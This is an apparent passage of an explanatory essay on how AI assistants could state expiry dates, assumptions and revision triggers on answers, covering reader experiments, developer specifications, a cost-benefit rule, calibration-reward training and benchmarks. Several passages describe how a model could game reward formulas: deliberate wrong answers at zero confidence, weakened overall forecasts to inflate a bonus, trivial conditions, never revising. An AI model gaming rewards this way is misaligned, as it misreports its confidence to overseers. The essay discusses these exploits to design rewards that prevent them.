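The assumptions group changed its ratings more often than the group with no exercise, although the effect was small (0.12 on Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 to 1). People could have changed their ratings in the wrong direction, so the better measure is how often they accepted work that contained an error. The assumptions group did so least often and the what-if group most often, a statistically significant difference with a Cramér's V of 0.19. But the assumptions group did not do significantly better than the group with no exercise.

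A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict even this. In that analysis, the assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the group that did no exercise. However, the adjusted results rank all four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, although the paper describes the two as consistent. The adjusted results also make tasks with errors look easier than tasks without them, while the raw results showed the opposite. The second analysis may have swapped right and wrong responses. If so, the assumptions exercise did help compared with no exercise. Until someone checks this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the exercise.

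The group that did both exercises rated them more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, but was not significantly better at catching errors than any other group. As with the hedges, how much people like an aid does not reliably indicate how much it helps them.

Even a clear benefit would not apply directly to an assistant's answers, because participants had to work out an assumption before they could continue, whereas the house buyer would only read "I am assuming that expensive oil will keep inflation high." In the 12 interviews that accompanied the experiment, one person looked for assumptions and noticed that the plan relied on information the AI had never received. That person might not have noticed the problem if the AI had listed the assumption at the end of its answer.

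### After the conversation ends

One question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname when participants took part, but by November 29 it was Guyana, according to a footnote in the paper. The change didn't affect the results because everyone had already answered. An expiry date would also have made no difference in any of these experiments, because participants decided within minutes of seeing the advice. None of the experiments gave them an expiry date or a revision trigger to act on later.

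The experiments can therefore show how the wording of an answer affects what people do with it immediately. They suggest that the buyer won't reject a forecast just because it includes a probability, and may well accept it without opening any sources. They can't show whether the buyer will remember in February that the answer expired on December 9.

Acting on a trigger takes even more effort, because the buyer has to read it, remember it for weeks, notice the inflation report and then change the plan. If each step had a 70% chance of success, only about 24% of buyers would complete all four. The 70% is illustrative, but people who seldom click a link in front of them probably won't be much better at following up on a report that comes out two months later. If an assistant or calendar reminded the buyer on the day, they wouldn't have to remember the trigger or notice the report themselves.

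A hedge lowers reliance on an answer immediately, whereas a good expiry date should lower it only after the date arrives. An experiment that ended on the first day would show that the date had no effect, or that it made the answer slightly more persuasive, as the intervals did in the sports experiments. It would not capture the benefit, which comes when someone reopens the answer in February and decides to check the rate again.

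## Which answers should carry conditions, and which should not?

An expiry date takes the house buyer a few seconds to read in December and could save them money in February. On most answers, it would take just as long to read and wouldn't help. Developers already tell their models to be open about uncertainty and old information, but an assistant that did this in every answer would make the few warnings that matter easy to miss.

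### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the headings of the early 2025 version. Both were guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published that October, context alone can override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a user who asks for one-word answers could unintentionally stop the model from stating its assumptions.

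OpenAI has since revised the document. It added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" on August 18, 2026 (*Model Release Notes*), and reorganised the text around five values in October (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. Being truthful about uncertainty doesn't settle which answers should state a date or an assumption, because an assistant can be truthful by saying only "I'm not sure".

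The latest system prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. If someone asks who holds an office, Claude should give the most recent name it knows, say it may be out of date and point to web search. It should keep caveats brief and mention its cutoff only when relevant. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that Claude should say when it cannot verify a specific figure, name or fact that it states.

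Under one of these instructions, Claude should give a warning wherever its knowledge could be superseded. That covers nearly any fact about a living person, a company or a law, so a model that followed the instruction literally would add a warning to most answers, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The instruction depends only on whether an answer might change, not on what the user would lose if it did.

### A notice with dates in it

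The Opus 5 prompt also contains a good example of a dated claim, in a notice about export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended access to both three days later to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Bove (2026) gives the same account of how the episode ended in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so the model might have denied them without the notice. Willison (2026) quotes the notice and explains that it is meant to prevent wrong answers about the controls.

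The notice dates each event and links to Anthropic's statement. It also says that Claude knows about these events only from the notice and that there may be newer developments. Claude should therefore look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise suggest that the person check Anthropic's site.

The wording is the same in all three versions, and the dated statements were as true in November as in July. Undated remarks in the same prompt have become outdated. Anthropic sends some sensitive queries from Fable users to Opus 5 instead, and according to the prompt, people may find this confusing because "it's very recent!" That remark is still in the November version, 108 days after the first version, even though Anthropic edited the sentence just before it twice, to add Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2.

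The July version also lists Fable 5 among the most recent models. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, but the next version of the Opus 5 prompt is dated October 30. Unless Anthropic made an unpublished update in between, Opus 5 had an outdated list of Anthropic's newest models for about two months. If the list had begun "As of July 24, 2026", it would have remained true, and Claude would have had a reason to check it.

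The notice has no expiry date and doesn't name the developments that would matter. An expiry date would add little because Anthropic tells Claude to look for news every time, so the person has to check for news only when Claude can't.

### The case for conditions

People often use answers after the conversation ends. The buyer saved a reply, for example, and others paste answers into emails and reports, where readers may not know when the assistant wrote them or even that it did. A condition written into the answer stays with it when people save or paste it.

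Users also can't easily see how old the model's information is. Anthropic's help page lists cutoffs for models up to Fable 5, so someone using a later model has to look elsewhere. People can switch models mid-conversation, and Anthropic warns Claude that earlier messages may correctly give a different cutoff. A user who has chosen Fable 5.1, whose reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, may even get a reply from Opus 5, whose knowledge ends in May. One month will rarely matter, but a user who looks up the cutoff for the model they chose could still have the wrong date for the reply.

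The best argument, I think it is fair to say of the mortgage case, concerns users who know something the model doesn't.

 

Suppose an assistant with an April cutoff and no search forecasts mortgage rates on the assumption that the Federal Reserve won't raise its rate this year. If the Fed has since raised it, a buyer who has read the news can discard the forecast at once. They couldn't have used that news if the assistant had only said "I'm not sure." A stated assumption can help the buyer as soon as they read it, but they would have to remember for weeks a trigger, which is a future event that would change the forecast.

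### What could go wrong

People may learn to skip conditions as they skip small print, since each pointless warning makes them less likely to notice the next useful one. The experiments on readers were too short to show how quickly this happens. The remedy is to use conditions rarely and make them specific, as in "Check again after the Federal Reserve's decision on December 9." A warning like "This information may be out of date" fits almost any answer, so it tells the reader almost nothing.

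A forecaster can also make a condition so broad that the forecast can never be wrong. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts at 90%, each "assuming no major surprises", and 70 come true. If they blame surprises for 22 of the 30 misses and exclude those forecasts, 70 of the remaining 78 came true, or about 90%, so they appear well calibrated. To prevent this, other people have to be able to check whether the condition was met, and the assistant has to give an overall probability that counts whatever happens. In the earlier mortgage answer, the 70% covers both the case where inflation falls below 3% and the case where it doesn't.

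Dates can look more exact than the evidence behind them. The earlier half-life calculation for a football coach put the expiry date in late October. Naming a particular day would be falsely precise and pointless, since waiting another month lowers the chance that the answer holds only from 80% to 78%. The assistant could say "check again in the autumn" and keep exact dates for scheduled events. When in doubt, it should choose an earlier date, because checking too late can do much more harm than wasting a minute by checking too soon.

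Finally, an assistant should not add a condition that leaves the user to do work the assistant could do itself. In the prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to use its tools before asking the person to look something up. An assistant that can search should find today's mortgage rate instead of warning that its figure is old.

No search can find next week's Federal Reserve decision yet, so the assistant could offer to set a reminder. Under the same prompt, Claude should respond to a request for a reminder by looking for a connected app that can create it, not just by drafting the text.

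### A rule for deciding

These arguments suggest weighing what a condition could save against what it costs to read. In its simplest form, the rule is to state a condition if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the condition fails before the user acts, *L* is the average loss if it fails and the user relies on the answer anyway, and *c* is the effort of reading the condition. The user must also be able to act differently on learning that the condition has failed, because otherwise stating it can't prevent the loss.

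The cost is small but not zero. A condition of 20 words takes about five seconds to read, which is worth 5 cents to someone who values their time at $36 an hour. Raising this to 25 cents makes some allowance for the attention that the condition takes away from later ones. (These figures, and those in the rest of the section, are illustrative.)

The simple rule would still produce too many conditions, because it assumes that every reader acts on them and that checking is free. If a share *h* of readers check, and each check costs *k*, the expected benefit is *h* × (*p* × *L* − *k*). The condition is worth stating when this exceeds *c*, or

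*p* × *L* > *k* + *c*/*h*

If a quarter of readers check and each check takes $1 worth of their time, the threshold is $1 + $0.25/0.25, or $2. An assistant should therefore add a condition when the expected loss without it is more than about $2.

To find the best candidates for a condition, an assistant can rank assumptions by how much they would move the forecast. It still needs the rule to decide whether any of them is worth stating.

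### Four answers

The table applies the rule to four kinds of answer.

| Answer | Chance it fails before use | Average loss if it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year the Berlin Wall fell | One in a million | $100 | $0.0001 |
| The name of PayPal's chief executive, for a letter | 11% | $20 | $2.20 |
| Next year's income limit for a tax credit | 80% | $25 | $20 |
| The price of a house in a year's time | 25% | $4,000 | $1,000 |

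A historical fact, such as "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989," needs no condition. The assistant could have the year wrong, but adding an expiry date wouldn't correct it.

**The executive's name** is a less clear case. Suppose the assistant can't search, its knowledge ends in January 2026, and someone asks on December 5 who runs PayPal so they can send a complaint. If half of chief executives leave within five years, there is an 11% chance that this one has left in the ten months since January. The answer should be "Alex Chriss, as of January 2026. It's worth checking PayPal's website before you send the letter." The check would show that Enrique Lores took over in March.

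Friends holding a quiz would not need a warning about the same name, but a supplier about to send a contract would badly need one. Anthropic's instruction requires a warning in every case. If the assistant can search, it should look up the name, which makes the warning unnecessary.

A freelancer wants to know how much they can earn next year and still claim a $500 tax credit. The limit is $40,000 for 2026, and the government sets a new one each January. There is an 80% chance that the limit will change, but only a 5% chance that the change will cost this freelancer the credit, so the expected loss is $25. The assistant should say, "The limit is $40,000 for 2026. A new limit applies from January 1, so you'll need to check it before you plan next year's work." If the freelancer is only filling in a return for 2026, stating the year with the limit is enough.

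The stakes are highest for **the price forecast**. Our buyer is considering a $400,000 house, will decide by the end of June, and asks whether it will be worth more in December 2027. The assistant thinks there is a 25% chance that mortgage rates will go above 8% before the buyer decides. If they do, relying on the old forecast would cost the buyer an average of 1% of the price. The assistant should say, "There is a 60% chance the house will be worth more in December 2027 than it is now. If the average 30-year mortgage rate goes above 8% before the end of June, I would lower that to 40%." By the law of total probability, the forecast should rise to about 67% if rates stay at or below 8%.

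If the buyer is signing tomorrow, the trigger is useless because a rise in March would come too late to change the decision. The assistant should state the assumption instead: "This assumes mortgage rates will probably stay below 8%." The buyer can then judge before signing whether that is reasonable. Either version fits Anthropic's rule for financial questions, which is to give people the facts they need to decide for themselves rather than a confident recommendation.

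An assistant's estimates of these quantities would be rough, but the expected losses in the table range from a hundredth of a cent to $1,000, so the threshold doesn't have to be exact. Raising it fivefold would remove the condition from only one answer, the executive's name. The loss is the hardest quantity to estimate, because the assistant often doesn't know what the answer is for. If the user hasn't mentioned a use, such as a letter or a contract, and the stakes could be high, the assistant can ask.

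### When a warning is not enough

Some answers shouldn't come from memory, even with a condition attached. The October and November versions of the Opus 5 prompt cover parents' questions about over-the-counter medicine for a child. Claude should find the product's label and report the dose it gives for the child's age and weight. If Claude can't find the label, it should give no number and send the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

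The rule helps to explain why. Suppose a remembered dose has a 1% chance of being wrong for this product and child, and the average harm from a wrong dose is equivalent to losing $20,000. The expected loss is $200. If only a quarter of parents act on a warning, the expected loss is still $150, while the quick answer saves the parent only the minute it would take to read the bottle.

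## How could the behaviour be trained?

A developer could instruct an assistant to add a condition wherever the expected loss justifies one, but an instruction doesn't make the dates and probabilities accurate. To improve their accuracy, developers would probably use reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces answers, a formula or another model gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The usual rewards discourage a model from stating the limits of its answers.

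### Why ordinary training pays for guessing

When a question has a checkable answer, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the model sounds.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Training raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence then had a calibration error of 0.37. That equals the share of answers it got wrong, as it would if the model claimed to be 100% sure every time. On six other question sets, training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

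For the many questions with no checkable answer, developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to imitate them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise doubt and that models therefore learn to assert things, but it reports no experiment. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this bias in the datasets used to train an open reward model. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose emphatic texts slightly less often than plain ones, so they didn't favour extra certainty. The hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that the hedges themselves put raters off.

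In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of hedging by keeping the answer the same and changing only the wording. They tested five reward models on "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also gave the same response a higher score when it stated a higher numerical confidence, even if raters had rejected the response.

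Fein and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to subtract the direction in each reward model's hidden state that separates hedged answers from plain ones. Each model then scored the hedged version of an answer higher on questions it had judged wrongly, and the plain version higher on questions it had judged correctly.

A reward model might score "check again after December 9" higher than "I'm not sure" because the first is specific. A developer should test whether it does before using its scores, since a biased reward model could undo any training in stating validity conditions.

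### Paying for honest confidence

In July 2025, Damani and colleagues introduced a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right, and receives

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out to

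*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model does best by reporting *q* = *p*, which makes the second term zero. Its expected score is then *p*², which is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.01 if the model reports 10%, and −0.63 if it reports 90%.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules can also favour deliberate errors, even when combined with the reward for a right answer. Under the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the zero a model would get for a deliberate error at 0% confidence.

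The table compares RLCR with ordinary training alone, ordinary training plus a prompt for the model to analyse its uncertainty, and ordinary training plus a separate classifier. The classifier is a second copy of the original model, trained to predict whether each answer is right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
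|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with uncertainty prompt | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds, its calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half the error after ordinary training but still large. A developer who trained an assistant to give well-calibrated probabilities on trivia shouldn't assume that its mortgage forecasts would be well calibrated too.

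### What the follow-ups changed

The loss of accuracy may not be small everywhere. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics. RLCR's worst result was on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, where it scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary training. Over five mathematics tests, RLCR averaged 56.5% and ordinary training averaged 57.4%.

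Their alternative rewards the answer and the confidence separately, and each reward changes only how the model writes that part. It averaged 60.8%, with a calibration error of 0.13, close to RLCR's 0.14. However, it scores confidence by its absolute difference from a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. The target blends whether this answer was right with how often the model got the question right over several attempts. If the two count equally and the model succeeds 70% of the time, the target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart then does best by always saying 85%.

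*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in RLCR. Before this training, Qwen3-8B gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so the model seldom learned what reward a low confidence would bring. After training, it still relied on a few high values. On a harder test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

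Wang and colleagues fixed much of this by first training the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. RLCR's calibration error then fell from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on other subjects, and four similar methods improved too. A model learning to give expiry dates would probably need the same preparation. If it nearly always wrote "check again in six months", it would rarely produce "three weeks" or "five years", so training could rarely reinforce those answers when they scored better.

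*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right-or-wrong target with one based on how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. The calibration error on trivia questions was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a Brier reward. This method would work poorly for outdated facts, though, because models tend to repeat the same outdated answer, and the target would train them to be confident in it.

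Two other variants use more than one confidence estimate per response. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give several answers in one response, each with its own scored probability. On a medical test with three diagnoses per patient, the model named more correct diagnoses than a model trained with RLCR did in three separate attempts, but its top diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%). A forecast with an assumption also contains several probabilities, so a developer should check that the additional ones don't make the main one less accurate.

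All these methods train a model to judge whether an answer is correct now, not how long it will stay correct. The rewards in the next three subsections extend the same idea to validity conditions. Apart from the published work cited there, these rewards are illustrations.

### A reward for expiry dates

To score an expiry date, the developer first has to give it an exact meaning, such as "this is 80% likely to hold until then". If the model is honest, one fact in five should change before its date. Statisticians call such a date a quantile and score it with the pinball loss, which charges different rates for being early and being late:

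loss = 0.2 × (months by which the fact outlasts the date), if the date is too early

loss = 0.8 × (months by which the date overshoots the change), if the date is too late

Suppose a fact changes at month 10. The loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if the model stated month 6, and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if it stated month 12. The second date is closer, but its loss is twice as large because a reader who trusted it would have relied on an outdated fact for two months.

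With these rates, the model minimises its expected penalty by giving its honest date. Moving the date a month later reduces the penalty by 0.2 if the fact lasts long enough and increases it by 0.8 if it doesn't. When the fact has an 80% chance of lasting, the expected reduction and the expected increase are both 0.16, so the model gains nothing by moving the date either way.

Here is the average loss for a kind of fact with a half-life of two years, like the football coach's job in the earlier example. The date with the lowest average loss is 7.7 months after the cutoff.

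| Stated expiry date | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.45 |
| 8 months | 6.18 |
| 12 months | 6.38 |
| 24 months | 8.81 |

The loss is clearly higher for a date that is far too late, but differs little between three months and twelve. Chance affects the loss on any one fact much more than that difference does. If the model states a date of eight months and a coach stays for ten years, the loss is 22.4. The developer would therefore need a great many facts, and could use the logarithm of the time, which keeps a few long-lasting facts from dominating the total without changing the best date.

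#### Facts that haven't changed yet

If the training records cover 18 months, about 59% of the facts in this example will still be true when the records end. Dropping them would be a serious mistake because only the short-lived facts would remain. The model would then learn to give a period of just under three months instead of nearly eight.

The developer can keep these facts by treating any date after month 18 as month 18, both for when the fact stops holding and for the model's date. If a fact still holds at month 18, the penalty is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 when the model's date was month 6, and zero when it was month 18 or later. This doesn't change the best date if that date falls within the 18 months. For longer-lasting facts, the developer can't tell from the records whether a date is good or decades too late, so they would need older records or could accept "at least 18 months" as an answer.

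### A reward for assumptions

The assistant in the earlier house example gave the purchase a 60% chance overall, 70% if the buyer's old house sold in time and 20% if it didn't. If the developer scores the 70% forecast only when the old house sells in time, and discards it otherwise, a model could avoid every penalty by choosing conditions that never occur. For example, it could say that the purchase will certainly go through if the buyer wins the lottery this week, and the developer would almost never get to score that forecast.

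The developer should instead require a forecast for each branch and score the one for the branch that happens. If the old house sells and the purchase goes through, the penalty is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If neither happens, it is (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. Making a forecast conditional on a lottery win no longer helps the assistant avoid being scored, because the developer will nearly always score the forecast for a buyer who doesn't win.

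This still doesn't reward the model for choosing a useful condition. It could use the condition "if the Federal Reserve still exists", forecast 60% in that case, and score as well as it would with no condition. To prevent this, the developer can give a bonus equal to the penalty on the overall forecast minus the penalty on the forecast for the branch that happened. For an honest model, the average bonus equals the value of information calculated earlier, which is 0.04 for the sale of the old house and 0.0004 for the appraiser's visit.

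The bonus creates a new way to cheat, however. If the model reports an overall forecast of 50% when it believes 60%, the expected penalty on that forecast rises from 0.24 to 0.25 and the bonus rises from 0.04 to 0.05. The condition looks more informative because the model has weakened the forecast it is compared with. Let *f* be the overall forecast, *g* the forecast for the branch that happened, *y* the outcome (1 or 0) and *w* the weight on the bonus. The total reward is

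−(*f* − *y*)² + *w* × [(*f* − *y*)² − (*g* − *y*)²]

which is the same as

−(1 − *w*) × (*f* − *y*)² − *w* × (*g* − *y*)²

If *w* is below 1, misreporting the overall forecast still lowers the model's score. If *w* is exactly 1, the overall forecast doesn't affect the score, and if *w* is above 1, the model scores higher by making that forecast worse. A weight of one half would reward useful conditions while still penalising a misreported overall forecast.

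The model could also exploit the bonus by stating a condition that is nearly the same as the outcome. "If you have the keys by the end of February" would earn close to the largest possible bonus, 0.24, without giving the buyer any useful information. The developer could prevent this by accepting only conditions that become known well before the outcome. Rare conditions are harder to deal with. If an assumption holds 99% of the time, the developer can score the forecast for when it fails in only one case in a hundred, so the model gets little training on such forecasts.

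Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on a related task in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*. The model predicts how people will respond to something, such as a survey question or a painting, by listing the beliefs they might hold, estimating how common each one is and predicting what people with that belief would choose. The reward depends on how well the whole list predicts real choices, with a fixed penalty for each belief to discourage padding. In tests on opinions, images and conversations, this brought predictions for separate groups up to 44% closer to people's actual choices than the best alternative. The same penalty would suit assumptions, since each one takes time to read. But people in a population can hold different beliefs at the same time, whereas a forecaster's assumption either holds or fails, so the result shows only that a model can learn to break a probability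 into useful parts.

### A reward for triggers

For triggers, the developer can reward the model when its stated revision is close to its actual one. The actual revision comes from the simulation described earlier, in which a fresh copy of the model is given an invented inflation report. If the stated revision was a fall to 45% and the copy's forecast is 65%, the penalty is (0.45 − 0.65)² = 0.04. The copy's forecast may vary from run to run, so it would be better to average the forecasts of several copies.

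A model could do well on this test by never revising its forecasts. If it always predicts that it would stay at 70%, and always does, it gets a perfect score even though its forecasts are useless. The developer can prevent this by checking the predictions against the behaviour of a frozen copy of the model, which the reward for agreement doesn't change. Training then changes only the predictions. The model has to learn separately how to revise well, from a reward based on outcomes or on the quality of its reasoning.

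#### An agent trained on how it revises

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecasting agent on the quality of its reasoning. The agent searches the web and decides when to stop and write a belief state, a short record of its current probabilities, the reasons for them, the evidence so far and what to look up next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the record.

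Another model, GLM-5.2, scores each stretch of research on 15 criteria without access to the event's outcome. One criterion is whether the size and direction of a revision fit the new evidence. The reward is the average score, or −1 if the agent invented a fact or committed another serious error. Because the scores don't depend on the outcome, the agent can learn from a question that won't be settled for weeks, and a lucky guess doesn't raise the reward.

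In one case, the agent had to forecast whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a particular week. It put the probability at 98% after finding a high of $189.33. Then it read that only prices after the betting market opened would count, and it lowered the probability in steps to 45%. The price didn't reach $188 in the period that counted.

On 229 ForecastBench questions, the average Brier score of the agent's forecasts improved from 0.200 in its first belief state to 0.160 in its last. Its submitted forecasts scored 0.151. Without belief states, the untrained model scored 0.198 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.184.

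These results are promising, but they don't show that the rubric reliably teaches good revision. Any agent that finds useful evidence should improve as it works, and Chai and colleagues tracked beliefs only in trained agents. A second agent, trained on the same rubric with a different algorithm, got worse: its score went from 0.176 for its first beliefs to 0.183 for its last, while its average confidence rose from 70% to 75%. When the researchers used the first agent's algorithm and rubric without belief states, the score hardly changed (0.197). Rewarding revisions that look sensible to a judge is also risky, because in one earlier experiment models' explanations of their own answers became less accurate when they became more plausible.

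The agent also never has to state in advance what would change its answer. Its list of things to look up is close to this, and a developer could extend the list by asking how the agent expects to revise its answer after checking each item.

### Where the right answers would come from

Each reward needs records of what happened, and no single source covers all three conditions.

| Source | What it can teach | Main difficulty |
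|---|---|---|
| Dated Wikidata histories | Expiry dates for jobs, owners and similar facts | The facts are unusually tidy |
| Successive versions of medical guidelines | Expiry dates for advice | A new version leaves much of the advice unchanged |
| Resolved forecasting questions | Assumptions and triggers | Few questions come with a matching condition |

For forecasting questions, the developer could create the conditions by pairing questions on related subjects, such as whether inflation will fall below 3% by February and whether mortgage rates will be above 7% at the end of March. Once both questions are settled, the developer knows whether the inflation condition was met and how the mortgage-rate forecast turned out.

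The model must not already know the answers to the forecasting questions used to train it. If its training text says that a coach left in 2021, rewarding it for predicting how long the coach would stay teaches it to recall the date rather than estimate the length of the stay. Using only changes that happened after the model's training cutoff avoids this, but leaves a new model with only a few months of examples. A developer could get more examples from older records by removing the names and asking about "a coach in the second year of a three-year contract", although the model may still recognise some of them.

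Forecasting agents can also look up the outcomes of settled questions, so Chai and colleagues trained theirs on questions that were still open. They took some from the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and had a model write others that would be settled within three to seven days. Such short-term questions can be scored quickly, but they give a model no practice at judging what could change over six months.

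### Cheaper routes

A developer could start without any training, by using the system prompt to give the model today's date, its training cutoff and a calendar of scheduled events such as Federal Reserve meetings. Training can't supply today's date, which changes daily, or the calendar, which changes every year. But a prompt does much less to improve the model's probabilities. In the RLCR experiments, asking the model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

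The separate classifier did far better, at 0.07. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each at random, it gave the right answer higher confidence 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. Ma and colleagues' classifier helped much less, lowering the calibration error on the AIME problems only from 0.370 to 0.363. It was a small network that was given statistics about the words in an answer, while Damani and colleagues used a full language model that took the answer itself as input. The better classifier also costs more to run, since the developer has to run two large models for every reply.

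A classifier for one narrow job might be much smaller. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sends court documents to the right department. It has about 300 million parameters, gives a probability for each option and can answer "none of these". A first version agreed with the large language model already doing the job on 91% of test documents, though this measures agreement rather than accuracy. Nobody has tried such a model on expiry dates, but choosing one is a similar task, with options such as "no date needed", "within a month" and "within a year".

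Expiry dates suit a classifier best, because they depend mostly on the kind of fact and its history. The developer could retrain the classifier every month on recent changes without changing the assistant, and apply it to answers from several models. But a classifier that adds assumptions to a finished forecast could easily name a plausible one that the forecast doesn't depend on. The model that makes the forecast should therefore give the assumptions and triggers itself, along with the conditional probabilities, and training it to do this is probably worth the greater cost.

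## How could the behaviour be evaluated?

After training an assistant to state validity conditions, a developer needs to test whether the conditions are good. A high reward doesn't show that they are, because the model may have learned to exploit the reward formula. The benchmarks described below test related abilities, but none of them checks the conditions themselves.

### What existing benchmarks measure

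*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts that change, such as who leads a country or which club an athlete plays for. Its ten kinds of question draw most of their facts and dates from Wikidata. GPT-4o did best, with an average of 79.4% of answers exactly right, followed by Llama 3.1 70B with 72.5%.

Models did worse when the prompt included a paragraph from the wrong period. For example, a question about the US president in July 2007 might come with a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in 2024. Across five models, paragraphs from a later period lowered the score by an average of 48% of its original value, and paragraphs from an earlier period lowered it by 18%.

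The EvolveBench questions that come closest to testing whether a model can say when a claim expires are about who holds a position on a date in 2050. The only correct answer is "Unknown", which GPT-4o gave 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B only 2%. But 2050 is an easy case, and a model that answers correctly may still be unable to judge whether a football coach will keep the job until spring.

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also checked the dates in models' answers. Its benchmark, TDBench, uses databases that record when each fact started and stopped being true. Software turns these records into questions, such as which Brazilian president's term ended exactly four months before May 1, 2019. It produced 6,177 questions from Wikipedia data and 1,704 from databases on subjects such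 as carbon taxes and same-sex marriage laws. The table shows results for current facts from the Wikipedia data.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and right date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| Average of eight models | 56.9% | 35.2% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but Llama more often got both the answer and the date right. A model might, for instance, correctly name the king of Sweden but give the wrong date for the start of his reign. TDBench doesn't test whether a model can say how long a current answer will remain true.

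CruxBench, by Dai and colleagues, is the closest benchmark for triggers. For each of 293 betting-market questions, a model reads recent news and proposes a related question that should be settled within a particular 30-day period. The score is how much the market moves in response to the answer, on the same KL measure as in the conditional trees study. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. A question that nobody can settle scores zero, so a model can't raise its score by being vague.

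Small differences in a question's wording can greatly change its score. One market was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by December 31. Claude asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market, giving Claude's question a score of 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

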